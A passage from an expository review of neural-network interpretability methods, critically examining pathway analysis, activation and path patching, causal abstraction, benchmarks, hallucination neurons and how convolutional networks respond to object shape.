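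The surviving routes also carried information about the pictures. Wang and colleagues grouped photographs of tench, a kind of fish, by their routes. One group showed the fish from the side and another showed anglers holding it. They also studied adversarial pictures, which are altered slightly to make the network give a wrong answer. In the early layers, the routes of an altered picture resembled those of the original, but in later layers they resembled those of the class the network wrongly assigned.

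But a small subnetwork that gives the right answer may not be the one that produced it in the intact network. For example, the backup unit k from the previous section contributes only when h fails. For a corner with a shadow, keeping only k satisfies a pruning procedure just as well as keeping only h, even though k contributed nothing in the intact network.

Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, showed that this happens in VGG-16. They built a deliberately bad pruning procedure that removed the active unit with the least effect at each step. After it had removed 90% of the units, about 69% of those left had been silent when the intact network processed the same picture. The figure for Wang and colleagues' method was about 8%, but it was higher when the control values started at random numbers instead of 1. The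 2018 results are therefore more believable than the general method, because those results depend partly on a starting point that Wang and colleagues did not discuss.

Khakzar and colleagues instead rank units by their contribution in the intact network. Their simplest score multiplies a unit's activity by the gradient of the output with respect to that activity. This approximates the effect of switching the unit off, and a silent unit always gets zero. Their other score, integrated gradients, uses the average gradient as the activity rises from zero to its actual value. The scores can differ when two units duplicate each other. For example, if y = min(1, h₁ + h₂) and both units are 1, a small change in either has no effect, so the simple score is zero for both. Integrated gradients gives each unit 0.5 if we raise both together, because the output grows only during the first half of the rise.

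To check their pathways, they generated pictures that strongly activated the output through only the selected 2% of units. For a photograph of figs, the contribution-based pathways produced figs, while most of the pruned ones produced something like noise. They also used the pathways to mark important pixels, removed those pixels from whole training sets and retrained the networks. Accuracy fell about as much as it did when the pixels were chosen with Grad-CAM, an established method for marking important regions. These tests support the claim that the pathways carry information about relevant parts of the picture, but they don't show what operations the units on the pathways perform.

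### The diffusion pathways of Lyu and colleagues

Lyu and colleagues wanted to avoid searching for a pathway by optimisation. They take a trained VGG-16 and follow each pixel forwards through its filters. The procedure, which they call diffusion, works like this:

1. Start with the colour values of one pixel.
2. At each convolutional layer, rotate every filter by 180 degrees, add 1 to each of its weights, and use the result to spread the pixel's values to neighbouring positions in the next feature maps.
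3. Set the values to zero wherever the original network's rectifier was shut.
4. At each pooling layer, keep only the positions that the original pooling step selected.
5. Apply a channel mask, which keeps only the feature maps that are important for classification.
6. In each layer, add up what has reached each feature map. The total is the strength of the pathway from that pixel to that map.

The rotation is correct. A filter normally combines the values in a window into one position, and rotating it shows which positions a single pixel contributes to, and with what weights. For example, with the edge filter (1, −1), a lone bright pixel contributes −1 to the position on its left and 1 to its own position, which is the filter in reverse order.

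Lyu and colleagues define a part as the set of pixels with strong pathways to the same feature map. They record the fraction of the picture that each part covers. VGG-16 has 4,224 feature maps in its convolutional layers and 1,472 in its pooling layers, so each picture gets a list of 5,696 fractions, which they call its portion-hot representation.

VGG-16 reached 83% accuracy when trained on CIFAR-10 and 98% when trained on handwritten digits. In a picture of a car, an early layer divided the pixels into at least five parts, including the car's body and the background, while the last pooling layer typically had only three.

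For a statistical test, they took six pictures from each of the ten CIFAR categories and compared the variation in portion-hot representations between categories with the variation within them. This gave F = 2.98, above the 2.08 threshold for significance at the 5% level. Category accounts for about 35% of the variation among the 60 pictures, whereas random groups would account for about 15%.

They also tested 400 groups of three pictures: an original, an adversarial version of it, and a real picture from the category the network assigned to the adversarial version. The three kinds of distance differed significantly (F = 98.7, against a threshold of 3.0). The adversarial pictures were further from the real members of their new category than the originals were.

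### Do these pathways explain anything?

This procedure adds 1, applies a channel mask and leaves out the biases. Without those three changes, it would calculate exactly how much each pixel contributes to each feature map, which is the path sum from the beginning of this section, stopped at a chosen layer. The changes therefore need a good reason, and Lyu and colleagues say only that adding 1 makes the pathway grow stronger from layer to layer.

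Adding 1 to each weight changes what the filters do. Suppose two weights are 0.05 and −0.05, so that one input excites a unit and the other inhibits it equally. After the change they are 1.05 and 0.95, and both inputs excite the unit by nearly the same amount. The edge filter's weights change from 1 and −1 to 2 and 0, so it no longer detects edges. On an evenly white picture, it now gives 2 instead of 0.

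More generally,

Σ(w + 1)x = Σwx + Σx

The first term on the right is what the network calculates. The second is the sum of all the inputs in the window, which is the same for every filter in the layer. If the inputs are positive and no weight exceeds 0.05 in absolute value, the second term is at least 20 times as large as the first. A pathway's strength then depends mainly on how many open routes connect the pixel to the feature map, and hardly at all on whether the weights along them excite or inhibit.

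Adding 1 to each weight also removes the advantage that path products have over single weights. A path with weights 2 and 0.5 has a product of 1, and the product is still 1 if we double the first weight and halve the second. With 1 added to each weight, the product is 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 before the rescaling and 5 × 1.25 = 6.25 after it. Two networks that give identical outputs for every picture can therefore have different diffusion pathways.

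A count of open routes has some value, given how much Lakshminarayanan and Singh found in the gates. But it makes one of Lyu and colleagues' main findings less impressive, namely that the strongest pathways lead to the feature maps that are important for classification. The channel mask selects those maps in advance, so with the mask on, this has to be true. For a few pictures, they also made the comparison without the mask, and the ten strongest pathways in each layer nearly covered the ten largest feature maps. This is a fairer test, but a very active map usually has its gates open in many places, so the two lists would probably overlap anyway.

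The statistical results have a similar weakness. A network that classifies pictures with 83% accuracy must treat the categories differently somewhere inside, and a plain record of its activity should show those differences too. Lyu and colleagues do not compare their representation with such a record, so we can't tell what the pathways add. The test on 400 groups also treats 1,200 distances as independent, although each group of three pictures supplies three of them, which makes F = 98.7 hard to interpret.

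Their experiments with rotated and cropped pictures raise a more basic doubt about whether the representation explains the network's decisions, as it was supposed to. Some rotations changed the network's answer and others didn't, but in both cases the representation stayed closer to that of the original picture than to that of a picture from another category. This was true even when the network had put the rotated picture in that other category. The adversarial pictures gave similar results. This suggests that the representation follows the picture's appearance more closely than it follows the network's decision.

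Lyu and colleagues write that pathways allow them to test causal components, but they don't cut or change any pathway to see whether the answer changes. Bau and colleagues, whom they criticise for relying on statistics, did switch their units off. Lyu and colleagues also have no test that separates shape from colour, texture or background. They use the shape of a part to mean the outline of the region whose pixels reach a certain feature map. A unit that responds only to green texture would also produce a leaf-shaped region on a picture of a leaf. The outlines also changed when Lyu and colleagues did not allow parts to overlap.

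Even so, their complaint about stimulus-response methods is sound, because identical responses can come from different connections, as with the two corner detectors. They are right to look for an explanation in the network's weights, but their evidence that the pathways matter is still statistical, and it doesn't explain the network's sensitivity to shape.

### Changing one route at a time

Other researchers have found ways to intervene on pathways. Activation patching replaces a unit's activity with its activity on another input, and everything later in the network receives the new value. Path patching changes only what one component passes to another.

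The backup unit, k = max(0, c − h), shows why this is useful. For a corner with a shadow, c and h are 1, k is 0 and the output y = h + k is 1. Suppose we now use the value that h has when only the shadow is present, which is 0:

| Where the new value of h goes | h as the output receives it | k | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Everywhere | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Directly to the output only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
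| To k only | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Patching one route at a time shows that h has two effects of equal size in opposite directions. Because these effects cancel, patching h everywhere changes nothing and makes h look irrelevant.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used path patching in *Interpretability in the Wild* to study how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between words. When they removed some heads, others took over. Path patching needs a well-chosen second input because it can reveal only the effects of what differs between the two inputs.

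Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, chose their second input carefully. Their models take a picture and a question and answer in words or coordinates. For each picture they made a copy with one object erased and the background filled in. They ran the model on the copy, but gave one attention head the activity it had on the original, and measured how much of the model's ability to answer came back:

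mediation fraction = (P_copy − P_patched) / (P_copy − P_original)

P is the model's perplexity, which is lower when the model gives the correct answer a higher probability. A fraction of 1 means this head alone restored the answer, and 0 means it made no difference.

In 50 pictures, only a few heads had a large fraction. The ten heads most important for finding an object's position overlapped little with the ten most important for detecting whether the object was there. But switching off the heads important for recognition also made the models much worse at finding positions, which suggests that the models recognise an object first and then locate it.

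Schaumlöffel and colleagues also shuffled the patches inside an object's outline after the image encoder had processed them. They conclude that their models mostly use the patches to mark out a region, and that the arrangement of patches within it matters little. The smaller LLaVA model fits this conclusion, since its score for locating objects barely changed, from 35.34% to 35.30%. But InternVL's score fell from 72.64% to 37.70%, so arrangement mattered considerably for that model. Recognition barely changed in either model, but the encoder had already mixed information between patches, so each patch could carry information about the object's overall form before the shuffling.

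A patching experiment is more informative if researchers can predict a particular wrong answer instead of a general loss of ability. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, studied how a model keeps the colour of one object separate from the colour of another. They patched in activity from a picture with the two objects swapped, and from a picture in which one object was different. The first change mainly affected heads in layers 18 to 21, and the second affected heads in layers 21 to 27. This suggested that the model works out an object's position and then uses it to look up the object's features.

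If so, swapping the internal codes for two positions should make the model report the other object's colour. Assouel and colleagues calculated the average difference between the codes at two positions, added it to one object's patches and subtracted it from the other's. In layers 21 to 28, the swap produced the predicted answer with an efficacy of 93 to 99%, but it was far less effective in earlier layers. This is good evidence that the position codes play a causal role, although the test used a large vision-language model and simple coloured shapes.

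### Units that contribute together

A single pathway can also be too little to study. One edge of a corner means little without the other, and the tanh networks in the previous section separated their tasks only across combinations of units. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, March 2026) introduced a method for finding groups of units that affect the output together.

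They ran 50,000 ImageNet pictures through ResNet-50, a convolutional network with connections that skip layers. For each picture, they used integrated gradients to calculate how much each unit contributed to the highest class score. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on these contributions. This is a small network that learns to rebuild its input from a few patterns at a time, and here each pattern is a group of units that tend to contribute together. The rebuilt contributions accounted for about 85% of the variation in the originals.

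A unit's contribution shows whether it raises or lowers the output, which its activity alone does not. A rectified unit's activity is never negative, but the unit may still lower the output through a negative weight later in the network. In early layers, units that raised the score strongly at some positions in a picture tended to lower it strongly at others. In later layers, the two effects became less and less related.

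Melander and colleagues also switched off 2% of the units, chosen from the two patterns most relevant to the black widow spider. This greatly reduced accuracy on that class and barely affected others. When they kept only the selected units, the network could recognise little except black widows. Across all 1,000 classes, groups based on contributions worked better in such tests than groups based on activity. The method also worked on a vision transformer, but less well.

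The groups are useful for studying shape because a researcher can trace a group's contributions back to pixels and see which parts of an object drive it. In pictures of violins, this could pick out features such as shiny wood and hands. But the patterns include only positive contributions, so they leave out inhibition, and the diffusion pathways leave out nearly all of it. The patterns are also still sums, so if two edges contribute equally to a score, the method can group them without showing whether the network needs both or merely adds them up.

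### Tracing routes in language models

Attribution graphs, which Anthropic introduced in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), address part of this problem by tracing influence one step at a time. Researchers train a replacement for some of a language model's layers, made of features that are easier to interpret than the original units. They then run one prompt and hold the attention links fixed at the strengths they had on that prompt. The graph shows how much each active feature adds to each later feature's total input, before that later feature's threshold applies. For a corner detector, it would show what pushed the total above the threshold, not only what passed through afterwards.

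For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph led from features for Dallas to features for Texas, and from there to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This experiment is much stronger evidence for the route than the graph alone, because the graph is built from a replacement model that can process a prompt differently from the original. The graphs do not show why the attention links had the strengths they did. They also leave out inactive features, so they can miss effects that occurred because a feature was inactive. Anthropic's researchers reported that they got a satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

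In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), OpenAI's researchers changed the network instead. They trained small language models on computer code while forcing nearly all of the weights to be zero, so each unit has only a few connections and there are few routes to follow. For simple tasks, the part of the network sufficient for the behaviour was about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models of similar ability.

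One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that had opened it. The researchers could read the whole method from the weights. One unit detects any quotation mark and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text. This account includes the operation at each step, which the pathway scores for VGG-16 lack. But sparse models are much less efficient to train and run, and we can't infer from a circuit in one how an ordinary network does the same task. For convolutional networks trained in the usual way, researchers have come closest to this kind of account with the circuits that detect curves.

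## How can a proposed mechanism be tested?

OpenAI's researchers could read a whole method from the weights of their sparse model because so few weights were left. In an ordinary network, a researcher more often has a hypothesis about the mechanism and needs to find out whether it is true. Some tests are much easier to pass than others, as we can see in a network with only two units:

h₁ = max(0, a + b)

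h₂ = max(0, a + b − 1)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

As before, a and b are 1 when their edges are present and 0 when they are not.

| a | b | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one edge is present, a function called exclusive-or. There are at least two possible accounts of how the network computes it. On the logic account, h₁ stands for "at least one edge" (OR), h₂ stands for "both edges" (AND), and the output is "OR and not AND". On the counting account, h₁ is the number of edges, and the output unit subtracts 2 from that number when both are present.

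### Matching outputs

Both accounts give the right output for all four inputs. The formula |a − b| does too, although no part of it corresponds to either unit. A wrong output would refute an account, but getting every output right shows only that the account is behaviourally faithful.

### Faithful, complete and minimal circuits

A stronger test checks whether the parts named in an account produce the behavior it explains. Wang, Variengien and colleagues proposed three criteria for this and applied them to a circuit they had identified in GPT-2 small. The circuit predicts "Mary" after "John gave the drink to" when both names have appeared earlier in the text. Some of its attention heads detect that a name has occurred twice, others make later heads attend less to that name, and the last group copies the remaining name to the output.

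They measured performance by F, the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. F averaged 3.56 for the whole model, which scored the right name higher 99.3% of the time. To run the circuit alone, they held every attention head outside it at its average activity on sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. No name is repeated in those sentences, so the averages don't indicate which name is right.

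If M is the whole model, C is the circuit and K is any set of heads in the circuit, the criteria are:

- **Faithfulness.** The circuit performs about as well as the model, so |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- **Completeness.** The circuit contains everything the model uses. Removing K should therefore affect both in the same way, so that |F(M without K) − F(C without K)| is small whichever K we choose.
- **Minimality.** The circuit has no idle heads. For every head v, there is some K such that removing v as well as K makes a clear difference to the circuit's performance.

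Completeness matters because networks can be redundant. If either of two identical corner detectors is enough, a circuit containing just one of them is perfectly faithful. But if we remove that one from both the circuit and the network, only the network still works.

The circuit reached 87% of the model's performance, a faithfulness gap of 0.46. A simpler circuit, without the backup heads and the heads that work against the right answer, had a gap of only 0.1, so it would have ranked higher on faithfulness alone despite being less complete. The full circuit passed the minimality test, although some heads contributed as little as 1% of the original score.

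The full circuit did not pass every test of completeness. Its 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could only try a sample. The circuit and the model differed little for random subsets and for whole groups of similar heads. But when they searched for the worst case by adding one head at a time, they found subsets for which the difference reached 3.09, or 87% of the original score. They also left the layers of ordinary units between the attention steps untouched. When they removed all of these layers after the first, the model could not do the task, so the account leaves out something the model needs.

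These criteria show which parts matter, but much less about what each part does. In the exclusive-or network, the circuit consists of h₁ and h₂ under both the logic account and the counting account, so the criteria give no reason to prefer either.

### Swapping values between inputs

An interchange intervention can distinguish the two accounts. The researcher runs the network on one input, the base, but sets one part to the value it has on another input, the source. This step is activation patching. The researcher then makes the same swap in the hypothesis and compares the results.

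Take (1, 0) as the base and patch in h₂ from (1, 1). Both units are now 1, and the network's output is 1 − 2 = −1. The logic account predicts 0, because OR and AND are both true. The counting account predicts −1. Other swaps can produce six combinations of values in all:

| h₁ | h₂ | Network | Logic account | Counting account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
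| 0 | 1 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

There are 32 ways to choose a base, a source and one unit to swap. The counting account correctly predicts the output in all 32 cases, and the logic account does so in 20. The share of correct predictions, called the interchange intervention accuracy, is 100% for the counting account and 62.5% for the logic account.

But suppose we only ask whether the output is above 0.5. Then −2 and −1 both count as "no", 2 counts as "yes", and the logic account is also right in all 32 cases. It is then a correct but coarser description of the network. Whether it is good enough depends on what the next layer does with y, because a unit that added y to other evidence would respond differently to −1 and 0.

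*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives a general theory of such simplifications. A simple algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if we can reach it by ignoring some units, merging others into groups and merging some of their values, and interventions on the network still have the effects the algorithm predicts. Calling h₁ "OR" merges its values 1 and 2, and treating every output of 0 or less as "no" merges three more values. Checking that outputs match is the special case in which the base and the source are the same input, which is why it is such a weak test.

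Geiger and colleagues' main example is a task with two pairs of shapes. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. An obvious algorithm compares the shapes in each pair and then compares the two results. They set a network's weights by hand to carry out this algorithm, and confirmed that interchange interventions on the network and the algorithm always give the same answer. With three shapes there are 81 possible inputs, so there are 531,441 ways to choose a base and a separate source for each comparison. When they trained the same kind of network on the task, they could not tell from its weights whether it used the algorithm. They had to learn a rotation that mixed a layer's units into new combinations, which matched the algorithm's variables.

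### New inputs and rebuilt parts

An account can pass all of these tests on the same inputs used to develop it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish an explanation's accuracy, its fit to the data available when it was proposed, from its fruitfulness, its success with later data. For example, suppose the exclusive-or network is given two edges at half strength. The formula |a − b| predicts 0, but the network gives h₁ = 1, h₂ = 0 and an output of 1. The counting account predicts this output correctly if "counting" means adding the edges' strengths.

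Wang and colleagues used their circuit to predict when GPT-2 small would make mistakes. If the model finds the right name by detecting repetition, repeating both names should cause errors. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", and the share of wrong answers rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the inserted sentence repeated John's name instead, the share was 0.4%, so the increase wasn't caused simply by adding a sentence. This is good evidence for their account because they used it to predict which sentences would cause errors. But they concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit, and that some heads behaved in ways their account doesn't cover.

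*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests how well a circuit found on one kind of sentence works on other kinds for the same task. An automatic method built each circuit by choosing 5% of the connections in GPT-2. The circuit found from two-person sentences had a faithfulness score (higher is better) of 0.07 on those sentences and −0.62 on three-person sentences. A circuit found from sentences with letters in place of names scored 0.42 on the two-person sentences, so the first circuit's low scores partly reflect a poor choice of connections.

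The most demanding test is to build a part from the account alone and put it into the network, as researchers have done with a curve detector. If we replace h₁ with a true OR unit, which gives 1 when both edges are present, the output for two edges changes from 0 to −1. If we replace it with a unit that adds a and b, the output stays the same. A successful replacement shows that the account is detailed enough to run and that later layers can use the result. The replacement may still differ from the original in some details. For example, the adding unit works without a rectifier because a + b is never negative here.

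### How many explanations can pass?

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for every explanation of a single network that would pass the usual tests. Their network also computed exclusive-or, but it had two hidden layers of three units and learned its weights by training. They tried all possible circuits and found 85 that gave the right answers with the rest of the network deleted. They then looked for ways to interpret every unit in each circuit as a logic gate whose values fitted the unit's activity, and found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

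Interchange interventions did not identify a single explanation either. Méloux and colleagues used them to test two algorithms, and both achieved perfect accuracy. They found a total of 159 ways to match the algorithms' variables to the network's units.

In networks trained on various logic gates, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units each to five. The median number of perfect matches under interchange interventions rose from 8 to 3,700. Networks that had to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. A larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last layers.

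The circuit counts are less worrying than they seem because the circuits, like the pruned versions of VGG-16, may not be what the intact network uses, and many might fail a test of completeness. The interchange results are harder to dismiss because the algorithms also made correct predictions about a changed network.

Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring the simplest explanation would solve the problem, since it seems arbitrary to reject a very different account just because it has one more unit. If a unique explanation matters, they suggest requiring it to cover all of the network's states and to give a causal reason for leaving any part out. Researchers could also combine several kinds of test, or give up on uniqueness and ask only that an explanation be useful for prediction and control. In the two-unit network, reading exact outputs instead of yes or no was enough to rule out the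 logic account, so more precise measurements are worth trying before giving up on uniqueness.

### Mappings that fit any network

The rotation that Geiger and colleagues learned is a linear mapping, but a network might store a variable in a more complicated way. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) allowed any reversible mapping between a layer's activity and an algorithm's variables. They proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, every algorithm for a task then counts as a causal abstraction of every network that solves it.

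The most important assumptions are that no layer loses information about the input, and that some pattern of activity in each layer can produce any given output. A flexible mapping can then recover the whole input from the activity, compute the algorithm's output after a swap, and select activity that produces that output. Researchers would then credit the network with a computation that the mapping performs.

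Sutter and colleagues found that this also happens in practice, even in networks that cannot do the task. On the task with two pairs of shapes, their most flexible mappings reached an interchange intervention accuracy of over 80% in networks with random weights. They also tested Pythia, a family of language models, on a version of the task with Mary and John. An algorithm with one intermediate variable, the order of the names, achieved perfect accuracy in untrained models of every size they tried. The algorithm could also be matched to the two smallest models, even though they never learned the task.

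Linear mappings did better as a control. In the largest model, their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own accuracy during training but sometimes exceeded it, so even a linear mapping may partly learn the task by itself.

Sutter and colleagues recommend linear mappings when there is reason to think the network stores the relevant features linearly. Otherwise, researchers have to weigh a mapping's accuracy against its complexity, and there is no agreed way to do this. It helps to test the mapping on new cases. A mapping that had found a real variable for the order of names should have worked with any names, but accuracy was low when the names in the test sentences were different from those used to learn the mapping.

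### The choice of measurement

Random networks are also a useful control for other methods. Many researchers use a language model to describe what a feature responds to, then score the description by how well it predicts the feature's activity. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that these scores can be high even for random structure. A high score therefore means little until we compare it with the score from the same procedure on an untrained network.

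Hu and colleagues warn that the results of activation patching can depend on how researchers alter the input and which measure of the output they use. In the exclusive-or network, for example, h₂ is 0 and the output is 1 when one edge is present. Setting h₂ to zero therefore changes nothing, but setting it to its average over the four inputs, 0.25, lowers the output to 0.5, and patching in its value from (1, 1) lowers the output to −1.

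Features can also vary between runs of the same method. The sparse autoencoders from the previous section start from random weights, and Hu and colleagues cite a study in which separately trained autoencoders found different individual features. The subspaces formed by all combinations of those features were more reproducible. A mechanism described by a subspace may therefore be more reliable than one that depends on a particular feature.

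### Are there hallucination neurons?

In 2025 Gao and colleagues reported that a very small set of neurons in language models both predicts and influences hallucination (answers that the facts do not support). Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the work with a modified procedure on two small models from Google's Gemma family. They asked each model every question ten times and kept only the questions it always got right or always got wrong. They trained a probe on 348,160 neurons, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. The two to nine neurons with non-zero weights were the supposed hallucination neurons.

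The probes worked. Given one wrong and one right answer, the probe for the main model ranked them correctly 81% of the time on general trivia, 97% on biomedical questions and 63% on questions from web searches. Guessing would give 50%. To find out whether these were the neurons responsible for hallucination, Cavus and colleagues made five further checks:

| Question | Sign of trouble | Result for the main model |
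|---|---|---|
| Do neurons outside the set behave almost identically? | More than about 30% of the set correlate above 0.7 with an outsider | 19 of 22 did |
| Does resampling the data give the same set? | Average overlap below 0.7 | 0.45 to 0.69 |
| Does a probe that spreads weight over similar neurons favour the same ones? | Overlap below 50% | 0 to 25% |
| Does suppressing the set do more than suppressing random neurons in the same layers? | No extra effect | Trivia accuracy of 47.2%, against 48.2% for random neurons |
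| Do other datasets give the same set? | Overlap near zero | 0 to 4 shared neurons, and none common to all three |

When many neurons carry nearly the same signal, a penalty of this kind picks one of them more or less arbitrarily. Cavus and colleagues conclude that the neurons help to detect hallucinations but are not their only location. They call their thresholds rough guidelines and tested only two closely related models.

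Cavus and colleagues also conclude that the neurons have a causal effect, but their evidence is weaker than they suggest. Trivia accuracy was 49.6% without any intervention. Suppressing the chosen neurons lowered it by 2.4 points, but suppressing random neurons lowered it by 1.4 points. The significance test compared the chosen neurons with no intervention, not with random neurons. The drop in accuracy is also odd, since suppressing neurons that cause hallucinations should raise it. The probe selects any neuron with a non-zero weight, so the set may include neurons that signal correct answers. They also didn't check whether the intervention damaged the model's other abilities.

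### Which findings carry over?

Joshi and colleagues argue that many interpretability findings fail on new inputs because researchers claim more than their experiments can support. They sort claims into three kinds, using a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and evidence for one kind is not enough to support the next. For a language model that refuses some requests, an associational claim is that certain activity predicts refusal. An interventional claim is that changing this activity alters how often the model refuses. A counterfactual claim is that, for one particular request, a different value of this activity would have made the model refuse.

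A pilot study examined 186 claims in 50 papers and found that readers could take about half of them to mean more than the evidence showed. A typical case was a patching experiment described as finding "the" circuit. Because the study judged claims partly by verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely, it is better evidence of unclear language than of false results.

Patching in both directions helps test a mechanism when a network has redundant parts. If a network has two identical corner detectors and either can produce the output alone, switching off one leaves the output intact, which shows only that this detector isn't necessary. Restoring it in a run where both are off brings the output back, which shows that it is sufficient.

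They also want researchers to say which explanations they cannot tell apart with their evidence. For example, if every cheerful text in a collection is about sport, a feature for cheerfulness and a feature for sport will look the same until someone tests a cheerful text about cooking. Researchers who know which explanations remain can work out where a finding might fail and test it there.

This is also their reply to Nanda and colleagues, who would judge interpretability by its success on useful tasks. Success on one task carries over to another only if it rules out explanations that would work on the first and fail on the second. That seems as true of practical tools as of theories.

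Joshi and colleagues are less convincing when they call counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. A researcher can run the same input twice with one value changed, whereas a doctor can't both give a patient a drug and withhold it. Researchers still have to decide what to hold fixed, as path patching showed, but they can try each option. It is harder to know what would happen on inputs that nobody has run.

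### Known mechanisms and benchmarks

To test a method for finding explanations, researchers need a system whose mechanism they already know. Jonas and Kording used a microprocessor. The hand-built network of Geiger and colleagues serves the same purpose, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi point to other evaluations based on synthetic tasks. A method that fails on such a system is hard to trust elsewhere, but success is weaker evidence, because a network built to have a clear mechanism may be much easier to explain than a trained one.

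*MIB* (2025) describes the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which compares methods on language models. The first part tests how well a method finds the circuit behind a behaviour. It scores faithfulness over a range of circuit sizes, so a method cannot score well just by choosing a convenient size. The second part tests whether a method can find where a model stores a given variable, by checking whether changing the variable there alters the behaviour as expected.

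The best methods for finding circuits either estimated each component's effect on the output or learned which components to keep. The best methods for finding variables trained on labelled examples of the variable. Sparse autoencoders did no better than the original units.

Later in 2025, the benchmark's organisers invited other researchers to compete. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods using non-linear functions substantially improved results on finding variables. Sutter and colleagues' work gives reason for caution about these gains, because a flexible mapping can score well by learning the task itself. Running the same methods on untrained copies of the models would show how much of the improvement comes from the mapping.

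## What does it mean for a network to be sensitive to object shape?

To test a proposed mechanism, researchers need an exact description of what it is supposed to produce. A four-row table is enough for exclusive-or, but nobody has an equivalent for shape. Researchers who disagree about whether networks are sensitive to shape have often been measuring different abilities.

A network can be sensitive to the shape of a teapot in different ways. It might respond to the curve of a handle or a spout wherever one appears, which is sensitivity to local contour. It might label the object "teapot" even when its surface looks like a golf ball, which is what tests of shape bias measure. Or it might distinguish a teapot from a picture of the same parts rearranged, with the spout underneath the handle. This is sensitivity to configural shape, the arrangement of an object's parts.

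A network can have one of these without the others. If it recognised teapots by their spouts alone, it could have a shape bias of 100% and still classify the cut-up teapot as a teapot. Another network could detect every misplaced spout and still classify objects by their surface whenever surface and outline conflicted.

Psychologists usually use "shape" to mean arrangement. Ayzenberg and Behrmann, in *Does the brain's ventral visual pathway compute object shape?*, define global shape as the spatial arrangement of an object's features, largely independent of what the features look like. For example, a child can see that a stick figure is a person even though nothing in it resembles a real arm or leg.

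### Silhouettes and sawtooth edges

In *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016) showed colour, greyscale and silhouette versions of 61 drawings of everyday objects to people, for a tenth of a second each, and to three networks, including VGG-19, a deeper relative of VGG-16. The networks named 80 to 90% of the colour drawings correctly. Their accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points in greyscale and another 30 on silhouettes. People also found the silhouettes hardest, though they did better than the networks. A silhouette has no texture, so the networks must have used something about the outline to name the ones they got right.

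The same researchers also used nine invented shapes from an earlier study by Op de Beeck and colleagues. The shapes combined three overall proportions (tall, square and wide) with three styles of contour (spiky, smooth and cube-like). People grouped the shapes by contour style rather than proportions, and so did the upper layers of the networks. Kubilius and colleagues took this as evidence that networks learn to perceive shape much as people do. However, spikes and smooth curves are local features, so a network that registered only short pieces of contour could group the nine shapes in the same way. The result is therefore good evidence that the networks are sensitive to local contour, but weak evidence of anything more.

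Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, gave VGG-19 a wider range of pictures, all of which people recognise easily:

| Pictures | Correct first choice | Correct label in top five |
|---|---|---|
| 40 black silhouettes on white | 12 | 20 |
| 40 outline drawings | 0 | 2 |
| 20 glass figurines | 0 | 2 |
| 40 silhouettes filled with another object's texture, scored by shape | 5 | 8 |
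| The same 40, scored by texture | 4 | 7 |

An outline has the same contour as a silhouette, but the network's top five guesses included the correct object for only 3 of the 40 outlines, compared with 20 of the black silhouettes they were traced from. Making the silhouettes red reduced that number to 9. So the colour inside the contour mattered too, perhaps because photographs often show dark objects against a bright sky but rarely show bare outlines.

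The network's mistakes suggested that it was using small pieces of contour. For example, it labelled a simplified bear with straight edges as a warplane or a stretcher. To test this, Baker and colleagues chose six silhouettes that VGG-19 had recognised and rearranged their parts. The correct label was still among the network's top five for five of the six. People who saw the scrambled versions for one second recognised 23% of them, compared with 97% of intact silhouettes. When the researchers instead added a sawtooth edge to the original silhouettes, the network could no longer classify them accurately, but people had no difficulty.

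The contrast is clear, but it rests on six pictures chosen because the network had already recognised them. Scrambling also had some effect, since the network gave the right label an average probability 2.26 times higher for intact silhouettes than for scrambled ones. The results support the conclusion that VGG-19 can classify silhouettes without relying on the arrangement of their parts, which is slightly weaker than Baker and colleagues' conclusion that such networks have no access to global shape.

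### A cat with an elephant's skin

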